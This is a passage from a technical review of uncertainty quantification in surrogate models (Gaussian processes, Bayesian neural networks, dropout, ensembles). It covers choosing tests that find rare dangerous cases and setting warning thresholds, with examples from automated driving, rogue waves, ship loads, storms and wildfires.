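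The predicted uncertainty was judged by two measures. The distribution of normalised residuals shows whether the errors are as large as predicted, and the distribution of predicted standard deviations shows how much uncertainty the model predicts. A good model has normalised residuals with a variance of 1 and small standard deviations. Both measures are needed because small standard deviations may understate the error, while accurate ones may be too large to be useful.

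On the ship data with 10 inputs and 2,000 training simulations, the GP was well calibrated, and its epistemic uncertainty was among the lowest. Dropout and the ensemble were also well calibrated when they included the noise level. Without the noise level, the ensemble underestimated its errors, as expected with noisy data. The BNN also underestimated its errors, even though it included a noise level, and it was difficult to train. Guth and colleagues left the BNN out of the wave comparison after poor preliminary results.

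The GP also did well on the wave data with 4 inputs. With 20 inputs and 10,000 training simulations, its errors and predicted uncertainties were both large, but still consistent with each other overall. Dropout and the ensemble were much more precise. Dropout had the smallest uncertainties but somewhat underestimated its largest errors, which is a drawback for anyone concerned with extreme waves.

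Guth and colleagues recommend GPs for problems with few inputs or a simple underlying structure, and dropout for problems with many inputs. For dropout, they suggest switching off half the neurons. On the ship data, switching off 25 percent produced overconfident predictions with heavy-tailed residuals, and switching off 75 percent produced needlessly large uncertainties.

They also conclude that, in the simpler problems, the GP's uncertainty matched its errors in both size and location. Their two measures do not establish the match in location, since the constant prediction of 1.41 would give normalised residuals with the right variance without any information about where the errors are. Comparing uncertainty with error by bins or ranking would have tested this directly. A version of the ship problem in their appendix, with two inputs and 25 training simulations, gives further reason to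 doubt the match. The load changed most steeply along a diagonal band, but the GP's uncertainty largely did not reflect this band because the variance formula does not contain the outcomes. They call GPs the "gold standard" of uncertainty quantification, except for showing where uncertainty is highest.

### Different models called "BNN"

The BNN was the weakest method in this study, but the BNN in the driving benchmark had the highest likelihood in three of four scenarios. Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the literature uses "BNN" for quite different models.

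| Study | How the "BNN" represents its weights | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Winkelmann and colleagues | Dropout | Spread of predictions plus noise that varies with the input |
| Guth and colleagues | An independent Gaussian distribution for each weight | Spread of predictions plus one noise level for all inputs |
| Wager and colleagues | Dropout | Spread of predictions plus noise that varies with the input |
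| Rensmeyer and colleagues | Eight networks sampled from the distribution over weights | Disagreement between the networks, rescaled |

The dropout network of Guth and colleagues, the model most similar to the driving study's BNN, did well. The two studies broadly agree that dropout networks are a good choice for problems with 20 inputs and thousands of training tests. They also agree that these networks can underestimate some of their largest errors.

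The difference in the noise model still matters, because only a network with a variance output can attribute a rare extreme to local noise, as the driving study's BNN did in Lane Keeping. The good results for dropout on ship loads and waves are therefore little evidence of whether a network with a variance output would learn to predict such extremes. The constant noise level also could not do much harm in those two systems, since the real noise was roughly uniform in one and absent in the other.

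The scores also differ. The driving study ranked models mainly by likelihood, which depends on the accuracy of the mean as well as the predicted uncertainty. Normalised residuals measure only the size of the errors relative to the predicted standard deviations, so a GP with large errors and equally large standard deviations passes the check.

Even variational networks can behave differently from one another. The one in the turbulence study was among the best calibrated models tested there, unlike the BNN on the ship data. It had only 963 weights and biases, few enough for Grogan and colleagues to include the correlations between all of them. Describing these correlations for a network with eight layers of 250 neurons would take about 100 billion numbers, so Guth and colleagues treated the weights as independent.

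## Choosing the next tests so that dangerous cases enter the data

Ten critical tests among 10,000 are too few for any model or training loss to learn from reliably, and checks on held-out tests can only reveal the problem. To get more critical cases, engineers choose their tests in a loop:

1. Run some evenly spread tests and train a surrogate on the results.
2. Use the surrogate to predict a mean and a variance for many untested inputs, and calculate a score from them. The formula for the score is called an acquisition function.
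3. Run the tests with high scores.
4. Add the results to the data, retrain the surrogate and return to step 2.

Scoring an input takes far less time than simulating it, so a team can score a million inputs to choose the next 50 tests. The choice of score and what changes the surrogate's variance determine whether those 50 include dangerous cases.

### Why a GP can follow a fixed plan

The simplest score is the predictive variance. For a GP with fixed hyperparameters, this variance depends on the inputs of the earlier tests but not on their results. An engineer could therefore calculate the whole sequence of tests before running the first one.

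Suppose a single input runs from 0 to 8, the length scale is 1, and the first two tests are at 0 and 8. The variance is then highest at 4, so the third test goes there. The next two tests go to 2 and 6, and the four after that go close to 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the car leaves the road in the test at 2, the next test is still at 6. The loop doesn't test near 2 again until the other gaps between tests are as small as the gaps on either side of it.

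Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, asked when choosing measurements one by one is much better than fixing them all in advance. If the kernel is known and the criterion is variance or entropy, choosing one by one has no advantage, because the outcomes cannot change the plan. Outcomes matter only if the kernel's parameters are unknown and the engineer refits them between tests. For example, refitting can give an irrelevant input variable a long length scale, after which the algorithm stops choosing tests to explore it.

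The plan also fills the space poorly when there are many inputs. The variance tends to be highest at the corners of the permitted range because they are farthest from the other tests. With 20 inputs, the range has about a million corners, so 10,000 tests would reach fewer than 1 percent of them.

Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, shows how much effort this can waste. In a simplified linear model where each test varies only one input, the average model error is proportional to

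$$\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{n_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of input $i$ in ordinary use and $n_i$ is the number of tests that vary it. For a fixed total, the sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $s_i$. An input with a standard deviation of 2 and no effect on the outcome therefore gets twice as many tests as an input with a standard deviation of 1 that determines the outcome completely. According to Sapsis, common criteria based on information have the same blind spot when the noise level is known. When it is unknown, the observed outcomes can still have very little influence.

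A BNN's weight spread does respond to outcomes. In *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data*, Ziatdinov (2024) ran the same highest-uncertainty loop with a GP and with a small network whose weights were sampled with a form of HMC. On a two-dimensional map of a material's states, the network's tests concentrated on the sharp boundaries between states, while many of the GP's tests fell in areas where the outcome hardly changed. On five of six one-dimensional functions with jumps or sudden changes in behaviour, the network had a lower final error than the GP, whichever of three architectures Ziatdinov used.

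The network assumed the same noise variance at every input, so it could not model a sharp jump as local noise. Ziatdinov also tested only one or two inputs, and training the network took at least several times as much computation as training the GP. A team could save time by collecting data with a GP and fitting a network once at the end, but Ziatdinov doubts that this would work as well, because too few of the GP's tests would be near the jumps.

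### Epistemic or total variance

When a BNN has a variance output, the engineer must choose which part of its predictive variance to use as the score. The invented example below has three regions. The fifth column gives the expected information about the weights, which for Gaussian predictions is $\tfrac12\log(1+\text{epistemic variance}/\text{noise variance})$.

| Region | Noise standard deviation (m) | Epistemic standard deviation (m) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Information | Total variance (m²) |
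|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving, few tests so far | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| Unstable controller, learnable pattern treated as noise | 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 9.04 |
| Gusty wind, real noise | 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 9.04 |

Sampling by epistemic variance favours ordinary driving and rarely selects the unstable controller. The information score selects it even less often, because it divides by the noise variance, which the network has learned incorrectly. Total variance favours the unstable controller and the gusty wind equally. More tests in the wind will not reduce the noise there, so the loop keeps selecting windy cases.

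The model's predictions for the unstable controller and the wind are identical, so no score based on these numbers can distinguish the two. An engineer has to use some tests for reruns, as described earlier, and then retrain the model with a loss that gives the learnable extremes enough weight.

If the network has correctly separated noise from uncertainty about the function, epistemic uncertainty is the better score for learning that function. Depeweg and colleagues compared the two scores on three artificial problems, in a loop of 150 rounds repeated five times. Their BNN receives an extra random input, which lets it represent non-Gaussian noise. The table gives the log-likelihood on separate test data, where higher is better.

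| Problem | BNN, epistemic score | BNN, total score | GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies with the input | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Outcomes in two separate groups | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Movement with a sudden reset | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

The GP's results are poor partly because it assumed constant Gaussian noise, so they don't isolate the effect of its choice of tests. The two BNN scores differed most on the third problem, where an agent moves around a square and returns to the opposite side whenever it crosses one particular edge. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that edge, although data were scarcest elsewhere. The jump at the edge resembles a controller suddenly losing stability, and the result is evidence that an epistemic score can find such places when the network has not modelled them as noise.

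The result depended on how the researchers approximated the distribution over weights. The method used for the table split the uncertainty much as HMC did, but ordinary variational inference did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same weakness. Networks of this type trained with mean-field inference fit their training data well but split the uncertainty incorrectly, so a good fit does not guarantee that the epistemic score is right.

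### Aiming at the safety limit

Variance scores ignore where the safety limit is. In the second half of their driving study, Winkelmann and colleagues used a score that depends on it:

$$a(x)=1-2\,\big|P(x)-0.5\big|$$

$P(x)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is critical, calculated from the mean and the total variance. The score is 1 where $P(x) = 0.5$ and falls to 0 where $P(x)$ is 0 or 1. The table shows the score for lane keeping, with the limit at 3 m.

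| Prediction | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) | $P$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 in ten million | 6 in ten million |
| At the limit | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Confidently critical | 6 | 0.5 | almost 100% | 2 in a billion |
| Harmless mean, wide spread | 0.5 | 3 | 20% | 0.40 |

The last row shows an advantage of input-dependent uncertainty. A BNN that treats unstable runs as noise predicts a harmless mean at those inputs, but its wide spread still leads to tests there. A GP with the same mean and a uniform standard deviation of 0.5 m would hardly ever lead to tests there.

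Winkelmann and colleagues drew candidate inputs from an evenly spread sequence and accepted them at random so that the density of new tests was proportional to the score, rather than simply taking the highest scores. This method scales to many inputs and keeps a batch from bunching at a single point. The training sets grew to the same sizes as with evenly spread tests, again in ten rounds. When critical cases are rare, the program must check many candidates, but this took at most about 0.16 seconds per accepted test with any model.

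Targeted selection greatly increased the likelihood and clearly reduced the RMSE for critical reference tests. The best model trained on evenly spread tests often did worse than the worst model trained on targeted ones. Winkelmann and colleagues therefore concluded that choosing suitable tests matters more than choosing the model. The model still made a difference, since the BNN had the highest likelihood and the lowest RMSE for critical tests in three of the four scenarios. In some cases the RMSE stopped improving after a few rounds, so fewer rounds would have been enough.

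The size of the effect is plausible because evenly spread tests yield so few critical cases. In Parking, about one such test in 1,000 was critical, compared with about half of the tests run where a well-calibrated model gives a 50 percent probability of a critical result. The extra critical cases should also make a network less likely to treat extremes as noise, because extremes no longer make up a negligible share of the loss.

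The loop found most of the safety boundary efficiently but sometimes missed part of it. If the model predicts a harmless mean and a narrow spread for a dangerous region, the loop runs almost no tests there, so the model lacks the data to correct its prediction. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest giving more weight to uncertain predictions in future versions.

Targeted data also give a misleading failure rate. If 500 of 1,000 targeted tests are critical, the failure rate in ordinary use may still be one in 1,000. This is another reason to check calibration on tests that the model did not select.

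To estimate the failure rate itself, the score should include how common each situation is. Winkelmann and colleagues mention multiplying $P(x)$ by the density $p(x)$ of the input in ordinary use, but did not test this. Gong and Pan (2021) tested a related score in *Sequential Bayesian experimental design for estimation of extreme-event probability*, using a GP whose noise variance depends on the input. They multiply $p(x)$ by the model's uncertainty about the failure probability at $x$, so the loop favours common situations whose risk is still unclear.

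In one of Gong and Pan's examples, the average outcome at input $x$ is $(x-5)^2$, the noise has standard deviation $0.1+0.1x^2$, and a run fails when its outcome exceeds the limit of 9. The input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The boundary score is highest at 8, where the average outcome reaches the limit. But inputs near 6.5 are about 30 times as common, and although the average outcome there is only 2.25, the noise still takes 6 percent of runs over the limit. These inputs contribute about 3.5 times as much to the overall failure probability as inputs near 8, and Gong and Pan's method placed most of its later tests near 6.5.

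After 40 evenly spread tests, about 20 targeted ones brought the estimate to within 5 percent of the true probability. With evenly spread tests alone, the same GP still had a noticeable error after 100 tests. A GP with constant noise settled at three times the true probability, and more tests did not correct it. In a second example with two inputs, the constant-noise GP settled at 2.5 times the true value. It also overestimated the risk of extreme rolling in a simple model of a ship.

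Sampling where the noise is large was worthwhile here because the noise causes the failures. Such tests are wasted only if the goal is to learn the average outcome.

### Weighting tests by how unusual their outcome is

Some systems have no agreed safety limit, or the engineer wants to know the probability of every large outcome and not just of exceeding one value. Output-weighted sampling handles this by favouring inputs whose predicted outcome is rare. *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) developed scores of this kind for GPs, and Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, applied one of them to neural networks:

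$$a(x)=w(x)\,\sigma^2(x),\qquad\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p_\mu\big(\mu(x)\big)}$$

$p(x)$ is again the density of the input in ordinary use, and $p_\mu$ is the density of the predicted outcomes over all inputs. Suppose two inputs are equally common and have the same variance, but the model predicts a deviation of 0.5 m for the first and 3.5 m for the second. If $p_\mu$ is 1 per metre at 0.5 m and 0.001 per metre at 3.5 m, the second input scores 1,000 times as high. If the second input were 1,000 times as rare as the first, the two would score the same.

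Because the weight uses the predicted mean, the outcomes of earlier tests now affect which tests come next, even with a GP whose variance doesn't depend on those outcomes. But relying on the mean is a weakness if a BNN treats extreme outcomes as noise. The BNN then predicts a harmless mean for the unstable runs, which gives them a low weight, and if its sampled networks predict similar means, the epistemic variance is low too. The boundary score would at least reflect the wide total spread.

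Pickering and colleagues avoided this problem, since their networks had no variance output and their variance was simply the disagreement within an ensemble. The networks were neural operators, which take a whole curve as input, such as the shape of a wave, instead of the few numbers that generate it. The researchers judged each method by how well its surrogate reproduced the distribution of outcomes:

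$$e=\int\big|\log_{10}p_\mu(y)-\log_{10}p_{\text{true}}(y)\big|\,dy$$

The logarithm gives rare outcomes as much influence as common ones. A predicted density that is a tenth of the true density over a given range of outcomes adds the same error whether the true density there is 1 or one millionth.

In the first experiment, two random numbers controlled the infection rate in a simulated epidemic. Starting from three simulations, an ensemble of two networks closely matched the distribution of infections after about 50 more simulations. It left one region with very high infections unexplored, because the infection rates there were so improbable that they hardly affected the distribution. Skipping such regions is efficient for estimating overall risk, but someone who must rule out every severe failure would need to replace the input density $p(x)$ with a uniform one or examine those regions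 separately.

The second experiment simulated rogue waves, the rare extreme waves that Guth and colleagues also studied. With two, four and six inputs, networks with the weighted score learned the distribution faster than GPs or networks with a plain variance score or evenly spread tests. The GPs began to fail as the number of inputs grew. With 20 inputs and up to 5,000 simulations, only the weighted score worked. With the plain variance score and with evenly spread tests, the error grew as simulations were added. Pickering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on simulations that add complexity but reveal little about extremes.

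The loop mostly selected starting waves within two standard deviations of the average. These waves were close to an instability that could turn them into extreme waves, although they were neither common nor extreme themselves. A search limited to extreme inputs would have missed them.

Choosing up to 25 simulations at once worked as well as choosing them one at a time, so a team can run tests in parallel. To keep the inputs in a batch from clustering, the program takes the input with the highest score, discards all candidates within a minimum distance of it, and then takes the highest-scoring candidate left.

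Ensembles of two networks also did better than larger ensembles of up to 16. With two networks, the variance is half the squared difference between their predictions, a very rough estimate that is zero wherever they agree. Pickering and colleagues suspect that this roughness makes the search helpfully greedier. Larger ensembles gave more consistent results from one run to the next. Because the two-network estimate is so rough, an engineer who uses it to choose tests should not assume that it is good enough to flag individual inputs.

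In the third experiment, the models estimated the bending loads on a ship's hull from ten inputs, with each test chosen from 3,000 existing simulations. The networks with the weighted score again did best, although the GPs had been tuned much more carefully.

These results favour networks over GPs for finding extremes in systems with many inputs, but they do not show that the networks' variance was the reason. The networks received the whole wave, while the GPs received only the numbers that define it, and Pickering and colleagues attribute much of the networks' advantage to this difference. For the 20-input problem, they measured the error against 100,000 reference simulations, although a fully reliable reference distribution would have required more than ten million. They warn that their findings are empirical and come without guarantees.

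Gong and Pan (2023), in *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification*, identify two weaknesses in the weighted score. It puts too little emphasis on the inputs that lead to rare outcomes, and it relies on a surrogate that may be very inaccurate when tests are few and the system is complicated. They add two adjustable parameters to counter these weaknesses. The new version outperformed the original in several test cases, including some that earlier researchers had designed to demonstrate the original.

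### Starting without any extreme

All the scores that depend on outcomes need some hint of where the dangerous cases are, but how strong that hint must be is disputed. Pickering and colleagues, including Sapsis, started their 20-input search once with extreme waves in the data and once without, and the final errors were similar. Chang and Sapsis (2025) write in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* that such searches implicitly need at least a few extremes at the start, and otherwise explore at random until they find one.

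The two positions are compatible if the systems differ. A rogue wave grows out of smaller waves that vary in height, so a model can learn from harmless cases which direction leads to larger waves. Winkelmann and colleagues rely on the same effect when they note that their loop can approach the safety limit before its data include a critical test. If the largest deviation so far is 2 m, a prediction of 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m has a score of 0.05, tens of thousands of times the score of a prediction of 0.5 m. But if a controller works perfectly until it fails, harmless tests contain no such trend.

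In that case, only tests chosen without using the score can find the failure. If the dangerous region fills a thousandth of the input space, 1,000 tests drawn uniformly at random have about a 63 percent chance of hitting it, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95 percent chance. A team that chooses 1,000 of its 10,000 tests this way therefore has about a 37 percent chance of missing the region.

Chang and Sapsis propose a way to use other knowledge when the data contain no extremes. An engineer may know roughly how often large outcomes occur without knowing which inputs cause them, for example from theory or from records that list outcomes but not their causes. Their method adds this knowledge to the training loss:

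$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\mu(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,W_1\big(p_\mu,\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual squared error. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the model's predictions and a reference distribution, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For two lists of equal length, $W_1$ is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. If a model predicts 0 for all 100 inputs, and the reference has 99 outcomes of 0 and one of 10, the distance is 0.1. To bring it to 0, the model has to predict the large outcome of 10 for one input.

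The data and the reference distribution do not determine where a peak missing from the data lies. In a test with two inputs, Chang and Sapsis left a sharp peak out of the 100 training points. An ordinary network missed the peak, while networks trained with the new loss predicted one. But across 20 training runs, the position of the predicted peak had a standard deviation of 4.0, which is larger than the true peak's distance of 2.9 from the centre of the input distribution.

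They also trained a network to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones, using half a year of paired maps. As a reference, they used the true distribution of daily peak rainfall over 25 years, which a real user would not have. The network closely reproduced the frequency of extreme rainfall, whereas an ordinary network did not. Its individual maps were slightly less accurate, with an RMSE 8 percent higher overall and 9 to 10 percent higher on the days with the most extreme rain. On one day it predicted an extreme that did not occur.

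A model trained this way should therefore not be used to declare a particular input dangerous or safe. Chang and Sapsis suggest training several such models and running simulations at the inputs where they predict extreme outputs. This would give the loop specific candidates to test instead of a random search, but they have not yet tried it. The candidates would also depend on the reference distribution, and the accident records available for a new driving controller describe older controllers. In the rainfall study, assuming too heavy a tail raised the RMSE by up to about 13 percent compared with using the true tail.

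## Turning a prediction and its uncertainty into a warning

Most situations remain untested, however well a team chooses its tests. For each untested situation, the surrogate gives only a predictive mean and a standard deviation, and the team needs a rule for deciding which ones to inspect.

### Three rules applied to three inputs

A variance rule flags an input if its predicted standard deviation is large. A mean rule flags it if the predicted mean is near or beyond the safety limit. A probability rule uses both numbers to calculate the Gaussian probability of a critical outcome and flags the input if that probability is above a threshold.

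The table applies the rules to three lane-keeping inputs with a limit of 3 m. The thresholds are a standard deviation of 1 m, a mean of 2 m and a probability of 0.1.

| Input | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Probability above 3 m | Variance rule | Mean rule | Probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 in ten million | – | – | – |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 20% | flag | – | flag |
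| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 16% | – | flag | flag |

B and C are about equally likely to end in a lane departure, but the variance rule catches only B and the mean rule only C. The probability rule catches both. It is equivalent to flagging an input when

$$\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)>c$$

where $c$ is the limit and $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with the threshold probability. For a threshold of 0.1, $z$ is 1.28, and the left side is 1.1 m for A, 4.3 m for B and 3.1 m for C. The rule therefore adds a safety margin to the mean, and the margin is wider where the model is less certain. For any threshold below 0.5, $z$ is positive, so a larger standard deviation can add a flag but never remove one. If low values are dangerous, as with time to collision, the margin is subtracted and the rule flags values below the limit.

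### When the standard deviation hardly varies

Suppose a GP predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m for every input. The variance rule then cannot rank the inputs. The probability rule with a threshold of 0.1 flags every input whose mean is above 2.36 m, so it depends only on the mean. Changing the threshold or rescaling the uncertainty moves this cut-off but leaves the order of the inputs the same. For example, a standard deviation of 1 m everywhere lowers the cut-off to 1.72 m.

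This GP would still flag C, but it would give B the same prediction as A. To catch B, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to 3 in 10 million and inspect every input with a mean of 0.5 m or more.

Westermann and Evins (2021), in *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models*, trained a GP and a dropout network on 10,000 simulations of an office building, with 35 design inputs and 12 measures of yearly energy performance. The GP's standard deviations were nearly uniform and too small. The network's standard deviations varied clearly between designs, and its intervals were well calibrated.

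They then applied a variance rule to the network, sending the 10 percent of test designs with the highest uncertainty to the full simulator, which takes about two minutes per design. For gas heating, the network's 90th-percentile error fell from 21.4 percent on all test designs to 16.7 percent on those not sent to the simulator. It fell to 15.0 percent when 20 percent of designs were sent. An ordinary network without dropout had a 90th-percentile error of 18.3 percent with no designs sent to the simulator, so part of the gain made up for accuracy lost to dropout.

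A variance rule suits this task because the aim was to find poor predictions, whatever the outcome.

### When the model labels a large variance as noise

A BNN that treats unstable runs as noise gives them a prediction like B's, with a harmless mean and a wide spread. The probability rule can still flag these runs because it uses the total variance, which includes both noise and ignorance. Mislabeling the instability as noise does no harm at this stage, provided that the engineer keeps the noise part of the variance and the network raises the variance only where the extremes occur.

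Leaving out the noise part because more data would not reduce it can greatly understate the risk. The unstable controller from the previous section has a noise standard deviation of 3 m and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.2 m. With a mean of 0.5 m, the total variance gives a 20 percent probability of leaving the lane. With the epistemic part alone, the limit is 12.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability is practically zero.

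The warning also fails if the extremes are spread thinly among ordinary runs that the network cannot tell apart from them. Suppose ordinary runs have a mean of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and extreme runs end at 3.5 m. If the network keeps its mean at 0.5 m and learns the best variance for that mean, its predictions depend on the share of extreme runs in the group:

| Extreme runs in the group | Predicted standard deviation (m) | Predicted probability above 3 m |
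|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 12% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.58 | 8 in a million |

A threshold of 0.1 flags the first two groups. In the third, one run in ten leaves the lane, but the predicted probability is below 0.01. In the last, the standard deviation is only 16 percent larger than for ordinary driving, so a variance rule would rarely flag that group either.

### Learned variance as a sign of an inadequate model

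Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, offers evidence that a variance output can reveal errors not caused by noise. Some agents plan with a learned model of their surroundings, but a wrong model can ruin what they learn. In selective planning, an agent uses its model only where the predictions seem accurate.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, studied models that are too small to represent the function they are learning. They first trained networks on 5,000 noise-free points from the curve $y=x+\sin 4x+\sin 13x$. The smaller networks could not fit the whole curve. Their learned variance was large where they erred, but dropout and ensembles did not reliably reveal these errors. With enough data, the networks in an ensemble can all converge to the same wrong curve, so they disagree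 little even where they are wrong.

The researchers then tested planning on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a given height. Planning with a network of only 4 or 16 hidden neurons made the agent learn much worse. When the agent gave less weight to simulated steps with a high learned variance, it avoided this problem and learned faster than an agent without a model. Weighting by ensemble variance worked about as well at first, but performance collapsed later in training.

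Abbas and colleagues also trained an ensemble of 20 networks with variance outputs and tracked how strongly each part of the variance correlated with the squared error. During training, the correlation fell for the ensemble part and rose for the learned part, but it was always highest for the total variance. This supports using total variance as a flag when a model may be too simple for the system.

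However, a small variance does not prove that the model is adequate. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which an agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if it arrives at the right moment. Two lights come on when it wins. Nothing in the task is random, but the model lacks the memory to predict the lights, so it gives each light a 1-in-3 chance of coming on and the prize a 1-in-9 chance.

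With ten lights instead of two and the task otherwise the same, the model's predicted chance of winning, $q$, falls to 1 in 59,049. The variance of a win-or-lose result is proportional to $q(1-q)$, so it falls by a factor of about 5,800 even though the model is no better. Agents that relied on a sampled estimate of this variance did worse than an agent without a model.

Talvitie and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the range between the best and worst results the model considers possible, since that range does not depend on how probable they are. The extra lights did not affect their method for calculating this range when they used hand-coded models. With learned neural networks, the differences were less clear, and the ranges were sometimes so wide that the agent made little use of its model.

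An engineer could use a similar rule with a BNN and flag any input for which at least one sampled network predicts a critical outcome. This rule would flag the earlier example, in which one network in 50 predicted a deviation of 4 m, although the Gaussian probability was only 3 in ten million. It produces more false alarms as the number of sampled networks grows, and it does not help if every network predicts the same harmless mean.

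### Precision and recall in the driving benchmark

Two measures describe how well a rule separates critical cases from harmless ones. Recall is the share of critical cases that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are critical. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Winkelmann and colleagues evaluated the probability rule on models trained with tests near the safety limit. At a recall of 90 percent, the GP, the deep GP and the BNN each had a precision at least 100 times the natural frequency of critical cases in all four scenarios. But flagging the last tenth of critical cases sometimes required a threshold so low that precision fell to that natural frequency, which is no better than picking cases at random.

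Suppose 10 of 10,000 situations are critical, roughly the frequency in Parking. At 10 percent precision, the engineer finds nine of them by inspecting 90 situations. If precision then falls to 0.1 percent, the natural frequency of critical situations, the engineer must inspect all 10,000 to find the tenth.

The last tenth of critical cases have a harmless predicted mean and a narrow spread, like input A, so none of the three rules flags them at a practical threshold. The GP's good result at 90 percent recall suggests that warnings can be useful even when uncertainty is nearly uniform, as long as the mean is right for most critical cases.

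Winkelmann and colleagues also checked calibration by comparing observed recall with expected recall, the share of critical cases that a threshold should catch if the model's probabilities are correct. Observed recall was often higher than expected at low recalls and lower at high ones. The BNN was often less well calibrated than the other models, while the extra-trees model was well calibrated despite its poor results on other measures.

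A few confident mistakes can make actual recall much lower than expected recall. Suppose a model gives 100 inputs a 50 percent probability of failure and 9,900 inputs a probability of 1 in 100,000. If an engineer flags the 100, the expected recall is 99.8 percent. If 50 of the flagged inputs and ten of the others are failures, the actual recall is 83 percent. Anyone who sets a threshold to catch 99 percent of failures should therefore check that figure against observed failures.

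### Warnings during a simulated drive

Uncertainty can also serve as a warning while a car is driving. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this without a surrogate, on a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. They measured uncertainty by how much the predicted steering angle varied across the networks in an ensemble or across dropout passes. The networks did not output a variance, so the warnings used a variance rule with only epistemic uncertainty.

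The test data contained 265 failures in which the car left the road. Some happened in weather or light that the network had not seen in training, and others in normal conditions with deliberately faulty networks. To set the threshold without needing examples of failure, the researchers recorded the highest uncertainty in each short time window of normal driving, fitted a distribution to these values and chose a level that normal driving should rarely exceed.

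The table gives averages over all conditions and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. SelfOracle is an earlier method that measures how unfamiliar the camera image is.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% |

Recall for the large ensemble fell from 100 percent one second before the failure to 84 percent three seconds before. Earlier studies considered three seconds enough time to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour, but in moderately bad weather, recall at three seconds was only 70 percent.

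These results are good, but they probably overstate how well the methods would perform in use, because Grewal and colleagues reported each result at the threshold that worked best on the failures being tested. Precision also depends on how often failures occur. If 0.1 percent of one-second windows in normal driving trigger an alarm, there are 3.6 false alarms per hour. With one failure every 100 hours, that is about 360 false alarms per failure, so a system with 94 percent recall would have a precision of about 0.3 percent.

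Another way to check a flag is to look at what triggers it. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) categorised the 100 moments at which a driving model was most uncertain. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, which is also when its two most common types of mistake occurred. In the other 17, the uncertainty had no visible cause. This kind of review can show that alarms are plausible, but it misses mistakes made while uncertainty was low.

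### Storms and wildfires

An uncertainty threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. In *Uncertainty Aware Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Estimation from Satellite Data*, Lehmann, Gottschling and colleagues (2024) compared 12 methods of estimating a storm's wind speed and its uncertainty from satellite images. They withheld every estimate with a standard deviation above about 9 knots, a difference roughly large enough to change the storm's category.

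| Method | RMSE, all images (knots) | Share of images kept | RMSE, kept images (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a variance output | 9.95 | 62% | 7.85 |
| SWAG, which samples weights around the end of training | 9.78 | 11% | 4.36 |
| Variational BNN | 9.27 | 100% | 9.27 |

The variational BNN had the most accurate mean of any method, but its standard deviations were so small that it never triggered a flag. Six other methods, including a deep ensemble, had such large standard deviations that the rule withheld all or nearly all of their estimates. Ranking images by uncertainty and withholding a fixed share would avoid the problem of standard deviations that are too small or too large overall. It would still have trouble with rare extremes, because accuracy and uncertainty estimates both became much worse for the stronger hurricane categories, which had few training images.

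Some models extrapolate a pattern learned from weaker storms to stronger ones. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) fits a noise standard deviation that grows in proportion to wind speed, apart from a small constant. The fit worked below 42 metres per second, but there were too few stronger storms to test it. This extrapolation probably contributed to the model's overestimates of peak storm strength.

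More recent weather models still have this difficulty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that models have become substantially better at predicting where cyclones go, but that errors persist in predicted intensity and in the calibration of the forecasts. Near cyclones, GenCast had a better overall score than another model, FCN3, even though its predictions of peak winds were more biased.

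*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Camps-Valls and Papoutsis, 2025) directly compares the two parts of uncertainty. Its networks predict whether a fire will start at a given place in the Mediterranean region the next day. The paper uses the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

| Network | Noise part only | Epistemic part only | Both |
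|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.66 | – | – |
| Dropout | – | 0.72 | 0.72 |
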